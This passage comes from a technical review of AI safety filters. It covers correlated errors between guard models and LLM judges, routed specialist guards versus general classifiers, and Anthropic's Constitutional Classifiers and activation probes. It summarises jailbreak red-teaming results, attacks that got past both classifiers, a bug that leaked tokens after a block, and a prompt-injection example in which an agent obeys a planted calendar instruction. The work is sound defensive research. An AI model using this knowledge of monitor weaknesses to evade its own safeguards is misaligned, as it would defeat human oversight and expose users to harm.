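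where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and $k$ is the number of options, with the last factor averaged over questions. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as much as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

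Suppose two guard models each give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 items, each is right about 900, and they agree on 900. Independent guards with the same accuracy would be expected to agree at a rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so CAPA is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The two guards are wrong together on 50 items, while independent guards would be wrong together on 10. If each guard were right only half the time, the same 90% agreement would give a CAPA of 0.8, because independent guards would agree on half the items.

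When two detectors give yes-or-no verdicts and have equal error rates, CAPA equals the correlation coefficient ρ between their errors. If all the test items are harmful, every error is a miss, so CAPA can be used as ρ in the formula for the joint miss rate.

Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on two sets of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that developers' habit of building new models from old ones wouldn't affect the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficult inputs, the cause in Eckhardt and Lee's model, seem to explain little of the rise. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Early results for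 Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, suggested that a new architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

The researchers also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, marking each answer right or wrong without seeing the solution. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

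A guard model that checks a chatbot's answers does a similar job to these judges. If the same bias affects judgments of harm, the guard will be most lenient toward chatbots from its own model family, which would be a reason to choose a guard from a different family. This is a guess, because the judges graded answers for correctness, not safety.

### Judges from different companies

Work from 2026 tests judges more directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models pick the better of two answers and compared the picks with trusted labels. Their main panel was five small open models, each with two different prompts, which makes ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an effective number of judges,

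$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

which gives about 3.5 for the ten. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs made for safety training, it was 2.9. The formula describes how much independent evidence a vote or an average contains, so it suits a score ensemble better than a veto stack.

The strongest judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Among the six frontier judges in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07.

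These figures give a rough estimate of how much a veto stack would miss, if we treat the judges' errors as misses. Two strong judges that each miss 8% of harmful items, with ρ at 0.56, would both miss about 4.8%, so the second would catch only 40% of what the first lets through. A small open judge misses 34%, but with ρ at 0.07, it and a strong judge would both miss only about 3.6%. Adding the small judge to a strong one therefore catches more than adding a second strong judge, which is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's argument about intrusion detectors. But the small judge would also wrongly block far more harmless items, and its advantage might disappear if the two pairs were compared at the same false refusal rate.

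Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same on a different task. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families, but the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

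The evidence on shared families is mixed. Hossain and colleagues expected judges from the same family to share more errors. The correlation between these judges' errors was 0.19 higher on one dataset but 0.08 lower on RewardBench. However, two judges from one family in their panel were the same model with two prompts, so this is weak evidence about separate models from one developer. They also trained two Qwen judges that differed only in random seed, which gives a cleaner comparison. The errors of these two judges had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models.

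Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, the yes-or-no probability model from Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter, on grading text against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training data and disagreement among the human raters, but says its data aren't enough to distinguish them.

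### When the label is wrong

Disagreement among raters is a problem for all of these measurements, because each study counts a model as wrong when it differs from the label. If the label is wrong, models that answer correctly will all be counted as wrong and will appear to fail together.

A few wrong labels can make two judges' errors look correlated when they are independent. Suppose each judge makes real errors on 4% of items, independently of the other, and 4% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong. Each judge then appears to be wrong on about 7.7% of items, and the correlation between their apparent errors is about 0.46. If each judge's real error rate were 20%, the same wrong labels would produce a correlation of only 0.08. Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the rise in shared errors as models become more accurate, because they account for a larger share of an accurate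 model's apparent errors.

Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, and the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this check on the ten open judges, which were right only about 63% of the time, and bad labels matter least for judges this inaccurate. Kohli's more reassuring check used the 179 items where at least 80 of 100 human annotators had chosen the same label. On these items, the effective number of judges rose only from 2.2 to 2.7 out of nine, so ambiguity explains some, but not most, of the shared error on that task.

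Labels for harmful content are probably less reliable than those for exam questions. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a small guard model, reports that a substantial share of the model's apparent errors came from ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. Some prompts labeled "safe" openly asked about lethal methods or planned thefts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people reviewed posts on which two moderation models had disagreed. The reviewers' agreement with each other about which model was right was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

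This makes one of Hossain and colleagues' results hard to interpret. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the three frontier judges matched the labels only 71% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. The judges may have made the same mistakes about safety, or they may have applied the same reasonable standard, one that differed from the labelers'.

### Two guard models from one family

Guard models differ from the general models in these studies because they are fine-tuned to apply a specific policy. This fine-tuning can make them either more similar to each other or less similar. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guard models from six families and found that a shared weakness was strongest in those trained on two datasets with the same imbalance in their labels. Guards built on different base models may therefore still fail together if they learned from similar examples.

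Guard models disagree with each other quite often. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, and the pairs that included ShieldGemma had 0.47 and 0.48. Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers and ShieldGemma 17%, so a kappa in that range implies that both flagged only about 9%. Each guard was also more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that general models often gave contrasting safety verdicts on the same answer. But kappa measures agreement on verdicts whether or not they are correct, so when only the second guard flags an answer, it could be catching a harmful answer that the first missed or blocking a safe one.

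*CorrectGuard* (2026) offers some evidence that a second model can catch a guard model's mistakes instead of repeating them. It trains or prompts a model to predict when a guard is wrong, then tests that model on unseen datasets. Models given worked examples in their prompt improved on the guard's accuracy for all three guards tested, though by less for the two stronger ones, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS. Among the fine-tuned models, Phi-4-14B improved on all three guards, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made results worse for the two stronger ones.

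A chatbot's own refusals are also a safety layer, and different models' refusals also fail together only partly. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven open models from three families on about 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful answer on 8.5% of the prompts, and all seven did on 3.5% of those, or about 18 prompts. That is a small number, but if the models failed independently, there would be practically none. Even if each model failed on 7% of the prompts, all seven would then fail together on fewer than one in 100 million.

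An operator who runs two guard models from one family should therefore expect them to share more misses than if their misses were independent, and probably somewhat more than two guards with different base models and training data would. The studies don't show how many more, since a correlation measured on exam questions or answer preferences may not hold for harmful prompts. They also don't show that using a second guard from another company solves the problem, or that one from the same family is useless. In the example with a CAPA of 0.44, the second guard would still catch half of what the first missed.

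The useful test is to run each candidate on the harmful items that the existing guard missed, at a threshold that keeps the filter's total false refusals the same. Rereading the items that every candidate misses also helps, because some will turn out to be harmless items mislabeled as harmful.

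## One general classifier against routed specialists

An operator can also give several models different jobs, as in a router with specialists. The main alternative is a general guard model that covers every harm in its policy. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) traces that design to Llama Guard, which Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 2 to give a safe or unsafe verdict under a policy in its prompt with six categories of harm. Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard follow the same pattern.

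Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that one model struggles when different harms need different decision boundaries between what to flag and what to allow. Their example is an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. Nothing in the text is hateful, violent or obviously criminal, so the guard has to judge whether the user authorised the action. But it has to judge the words themselves to recognise hate speech. When developers train one model on both tasks, a change that improves one judgment can worsen the other, a problem they call task interference.

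### Fifteen harms from nine datasets

To test the claim, Mo and colleagues built a benchmark, GuardZoo, from nine existing safety datasets whose categories overlapped and had different names. They merged the categories into 15 and relabelled all 32,460 samples, which include single prompts, conversations and logs of agents using tools. About half the samples (16,423) are unsafe, and 35% of those belong to more than one category. In one sample, an assistant reads a calendar entry containing a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and obeys it. This sample is labelled as agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

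Three language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) first labelled every sample. If all three agreed on both the verdict and the exact categories, the team kept their label. Human annotators settled the rest. The models alone supplied 20,133 of the labels, or 62%, although the paper describes the benchmark as human-annotated. Such models often make the same mistakes, so some of the unanimous labels are probably wrong, and a guard that judges those samples correctly is marked wrong.

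### How the router and specialists work

RouteGuard, the system that Mo and colleagues propose, has five specialists. One handles agent safety. Another covers cyberattacks, copyright and sensitive information. A third covers physical harm, including weapons, drugs, self-harm and the abuse of children or animals. The last two cover non-violent misconduct and social harms, such as hate, misinformation and sexual content. (The published list omits the category for terrorism and organised crime, so it isn't clear which specialist handles it.)

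The router is a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard model that reads the whole conversation and writes down a set of domains, such as {agent, cyber}. It can also write an empty set, in which case the system releases the item without any specialist reading it. Each specialist that the router picks then lists the categories it finds, or answers "none". If $R(x)$ is the set of specialists picked for item $x$, and $E_i(x)$ is the list from specialist $i$, the final verdict is the union of the lists:

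$$V(x) = \bigcup_{i \in R(x)} E_i(x)$$

The system treats an item as unsafe if any specialist the router picks flags it, so those specialists work as a veto stack. But if the router picks no specialists, the item is allowed and no later step can change that, so the system as a whole is a cascade for the decision to block or allow.

The filter is unlikely to catch a harmful item that goes only to the wrong specialist, because each specialist was trained to answer "none" for harms outside its domain. If the router sent a bomb recipe only to the social specialist, its correct answer would be "none". An item with several harms is more likely to be caught, since one suitable specialist is enough to block it, although the list of categories will then be incomplete.

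### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Mo and colleagues held out two of the nine datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, to represent unfamiliar data. They trained RouteGuard and the competing single models on 80% of the remaining samples and tested them on the other 20%. RouteGuard-4B and RouteGuard-8B have routers with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and each of their specialists has 0.6 billion.

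The table uses F1, which is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. Unsafe F1 measures how well a system tells safe items from unsafe ones. Category F1 measures whether it names the right harms in unsafe items, and the "micro" version pools all the categories, so common ones count for more. All figures are percentages.

| System, after fine-tuning | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: category F1 | Held out: accuracy | Held out: unsafe F1 | Held out: category F1 |
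|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-4B | 89.21 | 71.88 | 86.76 | 66.05 | 53.08 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.19 | 72.21 | 87.09 | 66.33 | 53.00 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.17 | 71.27 | 83.13 | 46.43 | 34.59 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.99 | 71.84 | 81.45 | 36.94 | 23.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.20 | 70.35 | 84.77 | 66.11 | 46.38 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 88.58 | 71.09 | 83.88 | 65.64 | 44.25 |

On familiar data, the best single model and the best routed system differ by 0.04 points of accuracy, or about two items in a test set of roughly 5,160. The specialists' lead on categories is also less than a point. Fine-tuning made far more difference than the design. Training on GuardZoo's own data and definitions raised Qwen3Guard-4B's score on the same test by 12 points, from 77%.

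The paper gives no miss rates or false refusal rates, but its scores and sample counts imply that both systems wrongly flagged roughly a fifth or more of the harmless test items. As with XSTest, the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

On the held-out data, the specialists led the best single model by almost seven points on categories and about two on accuracy, but by only 0.2 on unsafe F1, where RouteGuard-4B was slightly behind Llama Guard. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that, across the 6,663 held-out samples, RouteGuard-8B caught about 850 harmful items and Llama Guard about 990, while RouteGuard-8B wrongly flagged about 300 fewer harmless ones. RouteGuard-8B was therefore more accurate because it flagged fewer items overall. Without a comparison at the same false refusal rate, it isn't clear which is the better detector.

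Comparing RouteGuard with single models from its own family gives stronger evidence for specialists. RouteGuard-4B and the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-4B both started from Qwen3Guard. The single model nearly matched RouteGuard-4B on familiar data, but its unsafe F1 was 20 points lower on held-out data, so splitting the task seems to have helped. However, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did about as well as RouteGuard-4B on unsafe F1 without splitting the task, so choosing a different base model also closed the gap.

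How much the category results matter depends on how the operator uses them. A filter that blocks everything unsafe only has to decide whether content is unsafe, and the evidence that specialists help with that decision is weak. A service that shows a helpline after messages about suicide but closes an account for planning an attack also has to identify the kind of harm.

### What bad routing costs

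Mo and colleagues didn't publish the router's own error rate, but they tested the same five specialists with weaker routers. On familiar data, the best of these, a graph-based router, reached 80% accuracy. The worst, which copies the domains of the most similar training conversations, reached 71%. The systems with weaker routers scored 9 to 18 points lower than RouteGuard-4B.

Nearly all of the worst router's extra errors were misses. Judging from its scores, it caught about 1,100 fewer harmful items than RouteGuard-4B and also flagged fewer harmless ones. The same problem appears on a smaller scale when RouteGuard's own router has only 0.6 billion parameters. That version was 86.3% accurate, while a single fine-tuned Qwen3Guard of the same size was 87.4% accurate, although the RouteGuard version was still better at naming categories.

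A good router therefore needs to be fairly large and must process every input. RouteGuard-4B uses slightly more compute than a single 4-billion-parameter guard, unlike cascades that run a low-compute detector first.

### Where specialists helped

If task interference were a general problem, specialists should outperform single models in every domain. The table compares the small specialists with single fine-tuned Qwen3Guard models by average F1 over the categories in each domain.

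| Domain | Specialist, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 | 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 | 78.34 |
| Social harms | 70.66 | 68.94 | 74.23 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 | 82.80 |

The specialist's advantage is large only for agent safety, where a small specialist outscores a single model 13 times its size by 11 points. The large single model scores higher on social harms and non-violent misconduct. Making the specialists bigger barely changed their scores. These results fit a narrower version of the claim, that one model works well for most kinds of harmful text but less well when one of the harms consists of actions in a log.

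Mo and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from specialising or just from having five models. They trained five copies of a guard on all 15 categories, using different random seeds, and had a router choose among them. With a small router, a version that picked two copies slightly beat RouteGuard on macro F1, which counts every category equally. With a 4-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard was better, and the general copies gained little. Specialising seems to help only when the router is good enough at choosing between specialists.

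### Adding new harms one at a time

Specialists should also make a filter easier to extend, since a new harm needs only a new specialist and an updated router. Mo and colleagues simulated this by adding the five domains one at a time, starting with agent safety. For RouteGuard, they trained one new specialist at each step, left the earlier ones unchanged, and updated the router on a 20% sample of data from all the domains added so far. They fine-tuned the single models on each new domain in turn. The single models got worse at naming categories as domains were added, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, while RouteGuard largely kept its performance.

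This comparison favours RouteGuard, because its router kept training on examples of the old harms, while the single models trained only on new ones. A fairer test would compare it with a single model that also trains on some old data at each step. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes access to a sample of old data.

### One small model for several kinds of input

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the evidence that this comparison lacks. Its model also starts from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, but one set of weights handles prompts, answers, conversations and agent logs. After fine-tuning, the model's F1 on eight standard tests of prompts and answers fell by only 0.35 points on average, probably because the training data mixed the familiar formats with the new ones.

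Pham and colleagues took 1,000 public safety cases and had a language model rewrite each one in several formats. For instance, a request to leak private data could become a long conversation, a log of one agent calling a tool, or a log of several agents working together. They trained a classifier on safe and unsafe labels and added a contrastive loss, which pulls the classifier's representations of the same case together across formats and pushes those of different cases apart. Removing this loss lowered F1 on one agent benchmark from 66.4 to 42.6.

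They also penalised the model for being too confident. If $c$ is its confidence in its verdict on one version of a case, and $r$ is the average probability it gives to the correct label on the other versions, the penalty is

$$\lambda_{\text{over}}\max(0,\,c-r-\delta_+)^2+\lambda_{\text{under}}\max(0,\,r-c-\delta_-)^2$$

The two $\delta$ terms allow small differences without a penalty. Suppose the model is 95% confident about an agent log but gives the correct label an average probability of only 70% in the other formats. The gap is 25 points, so with a tolerance of 5 points, the penalty applies to the remaining 20. The weight on overconfidence, $\lambda_{\text{over}}$, is larger than the weight on underconfidence because a filter can send an uncertain case to a person but will probably act on a confident mistake. Every open guard the team tested had an average gap of more than 30 points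 between confidence and accuracy on at least one of three new benchmarks. UniGuard's gap was below 10 points on all three.

The table gives F1 for safe/unsafe classification on those benchmarks. ATBench contains agent logs, while the other two require the classifier to judge whether behaviour breaks a policy supplied with the input.

| Model | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
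| AgentDoG-4B | Agent logs | 71.10 | 60.64 | 65.92 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 |
| DynaGuard-4B | Policies written by users | 60.47 | 59.25 | 75.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and answers | 7.30 | 59.53 | 13.19 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Prompts and answers | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Several formats | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |

UniGuard never does badly, but a specialist beats it on each benchmark. Using the best specialist for each benchmark would average 78, compared with 69 for UniGuard, but sending agent logs to PolicyGuard would give an F1 of 7. A single model is therefore attractive if routing is unreliable. Operators usually know whether their software is checking a prompt or an agent log, so they can easily route by format. Routing by harm is harder because the router has to analyze the content first.

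Pham and colleagues show that one small model can cope with several formats, including agent logs, where RouteGuard's specialist had its largest advantage. They don't claim that UniGuard handles entirely new kinds of harm, and they note that synthetic logs may be simpler than real ones. Their results don't include harm categories.

### One model with several outputs

Opir, which Stepanov and Smechov released in May 2026, also combines several tasks in one model. It is an encoder that reads the text together with a list of candidate labels and scores every label in one pass, whereas Llama Guard and most of its successors generate a verdict word by word. It has separate outputs for whether the text is safe, types of toxicity, types of jailbreak and a broader set of harm categories. The developers organised its training around 996 labels, including harmless ones such as counterspeech and defensive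 cybersecurity.

The largest Opir model averaged a macro F1 of 0.8045 across 12 tests of safety classification. Nemotron Safety Guard v3, an 8-billion-parameter guard from NVIDIA, averaged 0.8061, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 0.7458. The Opir paper's conclusion ranks Opir first by average, but its results table puts it second. Stepanov and Smechov trained Opir partly on the training data from Aegis and WildGuard, which also supply four of the 12 tests. On the other eight, Opir averages about 0.76 and Nemotron 0.79.

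Opir typically took 26 milliseconds to answer on text of 1,024 tokens, compared with 98 for Nemotron, although Nemotron processed more items per second (62 against 51). Opir did poorly on OR-Bench, which contains many harmless prompts that look harmful. On the largest part of that benchmark, it chose the right category 50% of the time, compared with 73% for GLiGuard, another small encoder.

The Opir models also show weak evidence of task interference. The multilingual version that does every task averaged 0.686 on the 12 tests, while a multilingual version trained only to separate safe from unsafe content averaged 0.720 with fewer than 100 million parameters. The two use different encoders, so the extra tasks may not be the cause of the lower score.

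Opir and UniGuard make a reasonable case that an operator should try one well-trained model first. But neither study compares its model with a set of specialists trained on the same data, a comparison that Mo and colleagues did make.

### Two services in use

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a commercial example of a single general model. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, it is based on GPT-4o and scores content in all 13 categories. In OpenAI's accuracy figures, every narrower category is lower than the broader one it belongs to. For example, hate is 0.790 and threatening hate is 0.711, while violence is 0.875 and graphic violence is 0.822. Interference between categories could explain this, but the narrower categories are probably also rarer, which by itself lowers this measure.

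OpenAI does use a specialist classifier for one harm, images of child sexual abuse, and offers it to approved organisations. It tells developers not to send suspected images of this kind to its general model, whose category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

Microsoft's Azure filters use more separate detectors. The *Content filtering overview* describes a set of models that grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft calls these models an ensemble but doesn't explain how it combines them. By default, the filters block anything graded medium or high. Optional yes-or-no classifiers look for jailbreaks and for known text or code. Customers can also turn on a detector for instructions hidden in documents, such as emails or web pages. For agents, the filters can check the prompt, each tool call, what the tool returns and the final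 answer.

Azure's documentation describes no router. The filter runs the detectors that the customer has turned on, and any of them can trigger a block, so they form a veto stack. If one detector misses a harmful item, another can sometimes catch it, which RouteGuard doesn't allow. If a prompt uses a role-play trick to get instructions for violence, either the jailbreak detector or the violence detector might catch it.

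Using several detectors, any of which can block a request, doesn't help when the whole service fails. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the developer has to check the response for an error message to find out. OpenAI's endpoint can also return an error instead of scores, and OpenAI recommends that developers check for one. An application that ignores these errors can end up handling content that none of the service's detectors has checked.

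Neither company's documentation gives its filter's miss rate and false refusal rate, or how often its detectors miss the same items. Microsoft says no single estimate of accuracy would apply to every use, and advises customers to measure their own error rates, perhaps starting with 50 items per category. Fifty items are enough to notice a badly chosen threshold but too few to compare designs. If a detector misses 5 of 50 harmful items, its true miss rate could be from about 3% to 22%. Results may also vary by language, since Microsoft trained and tested its text models for the four harms on only eight languages.

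### Specialists are not a second opinion

RouteGuard's five specialists have different jobs, but they use the same technique and come from the same small Qwen3Guard model. The router comes from the same model family. An input that Qwen3Guard models misclassify, such as text in an unusual code, could get past both the router and the specialist behind it for the same reason.

The specialists also don't catch each other's misses. Running all five on every item would remove routing errors, but if the harm specialist missed a bomb recipe, the other four should still output "none". Redundancy would require at least two detectors for each kind of harm, preferably ones that miss different items.

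Llama Guard might make a good partner for RouteGuard, since it comes from another family and made different kinds of errors on the held-out data. That depends on how much the roughly 990 harmful items that Llama Guard caught overlap with the roughly 850 that RouteGuard caught. Mo and colleagues published separate scores for each system, so the overlap can't be determined from those scores.

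## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: two detectors, then one, then a mixed pair

While redesigning one filter three times, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared how closely some of its detectors agree. The filter is meant to keep Claude from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards on most questions in a field. Someone without scientific training would need many correct answers to build a weapon, so a jailbreak that works once is far less dangerous than one that works almost every time.

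### Two classifiers trained from a written policy

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, a veto stack in which one classifier checked the prompt, another checked the answer, and either could block. The team justified this design with the usual argument for layers.

The classifiers are named after their constitution, a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote examples of allowed and prohibited prompts and answers. The team then paraphrased and translated these examples to produce more, had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless text so that the classifiers wouldn't learn to block ordinary science. To cover a new kind of harm, the developers can change the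 constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

In automated tests, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against the model without classifiers and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's own refusals. They increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

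The team also invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than an estimated 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But this early version refused far more requests than the one that raised refusals by 0.38 points, so the two results come from different filters. Anthropic later reported that a bounty programme on the first generation did produce one universal jailbreak.

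One apparent success in the original programme came from a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### One classifier that reads both sides

Further testing showed that some attacks got past both classifiers because neither judged the answer together with the prompt. These attacks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. But the gap between those two figures worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

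In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these inputs were hard for both layers. A third detector that read only one side of the exchange would probably have missed them too.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens along with everything before it, and can stop the answer at any point. It stores its earlier calculations to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each batch. The researchers used their existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and found that it needed no special training to read the answers as well.

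Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack both designs, a practice known as red-teaming. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and language models graded each answer against a list of expected details. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to at least six of the eight questions each scored at least half as much as an unguarded model's.

Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the two-classifier system (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand). Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

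The exchange classifier, which checked both halves of a conversation, did better than the pair of classifiers that checked one half each, without being stricter. The researchers set both systems to refuse about 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and the pair refused 0.073%.

However, the halved rate is only weak evidence that the exchange classifier is more robust. If the two designs were equally robust, a gap at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The new design also used a larger model to read answers, since the old output classifier was smaller than Haiku, and this increased the compute needed to run the filter by 50%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model and not from seeing the prompt.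 Cunningham and colleagues note that an operator could still add an output classifier behind the exchange classifier, but they didn't test that combination.

### A smaller classifier in front

To reduce the cost, the researchers turned the filter into a cascade. A classifier about one-third the size of the main one screened every exchange and passed roughly 10% to the main classifier, which alone could trigger a refusal. They set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks.

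If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about 0.33, and running the main one on a tenth of the traffic adds 0.10. The total is 0.43 units, of which the small classifier accounts for 77%, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The new filter used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from moving the main classifier to a newer model, Haiku 4.5, and running it more efficiently, which had already cut compute by a factor of three without the cascade.

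Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand, almost exactly the rate for the single exchange classifier. A cascade isn't supposed to improve on its main detector, so this is about the best result the researchers could have hoped for. No attack from the bounty programme worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

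### How the probe works

The small classifier still had to process every exchange from the beginning, even though the protected model had already done so. An activation probe avoids this duplication by reusing the numbers the protected model computed.

A language model processes text through a series of layers (of the model, not of the filter), each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers joined the lists from all the model's layers into one, $\psi_t$, for the token at position $t$. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results and a constant:

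$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

The result, called a logit, is a score where 0 means a 50% probability of harm and higher scores mean a higher probability. For example, a logit of 2 corresponds to about 88%, and −3 to about 5%.

Individual tokens can produce misleading spikes, so in training the probe averages its logits over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one token gets a logit of 8, which alone would mean near-certain harm, but the 15 tokens before it each get −4. The average is −3.25, or a probability of about 4%, so the answer continues. In use, the probe instead takes a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then stores only one number between tokens.

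The other difficulty is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If two examples share the same opening and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the probe's score towards 50% throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet.

The researchers therefore gave each position its own weight in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

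$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label for the exchange, $\sigma$ converts a logit into a probability, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a probability far from the label. The constant $\tau$ controls how unevenly the positions are weighted. The researchers set it to 1, so a position with a logit of −4 gets about 1/1,100 of the weight of one with a logit of 3. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as its score is high once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, most of the penalty falls on the most confident false alarm. This weighting suits a filter that stops an answer the first time the score is too high.

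For a protected model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did worse when it read fewer of the model's layers, or when either the smoothing or the weighted loss was removed. With each detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe missed fewer attacks than the cascade's small classifier and almost as few as its main one.

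It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. WildChat contains all sorts of conversations, so two detectors with the same refusal rate on it can differ considerably in how often they refuse chemists and biologists. Those are the users a weapons filter is most likely to refuse by mistake.

### Why the probe and the classifier make a good pair

The researchers next averaged the logits of pairs of detectors. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together had the fewest misses of any pair they tested, and far fewer than either detector alone. Combining the two separate classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair takes more compute to run. All the combinations had the same refusal rate on WildChat, so the mixed pair's advantage doesn't come from blocking more of those conversations.

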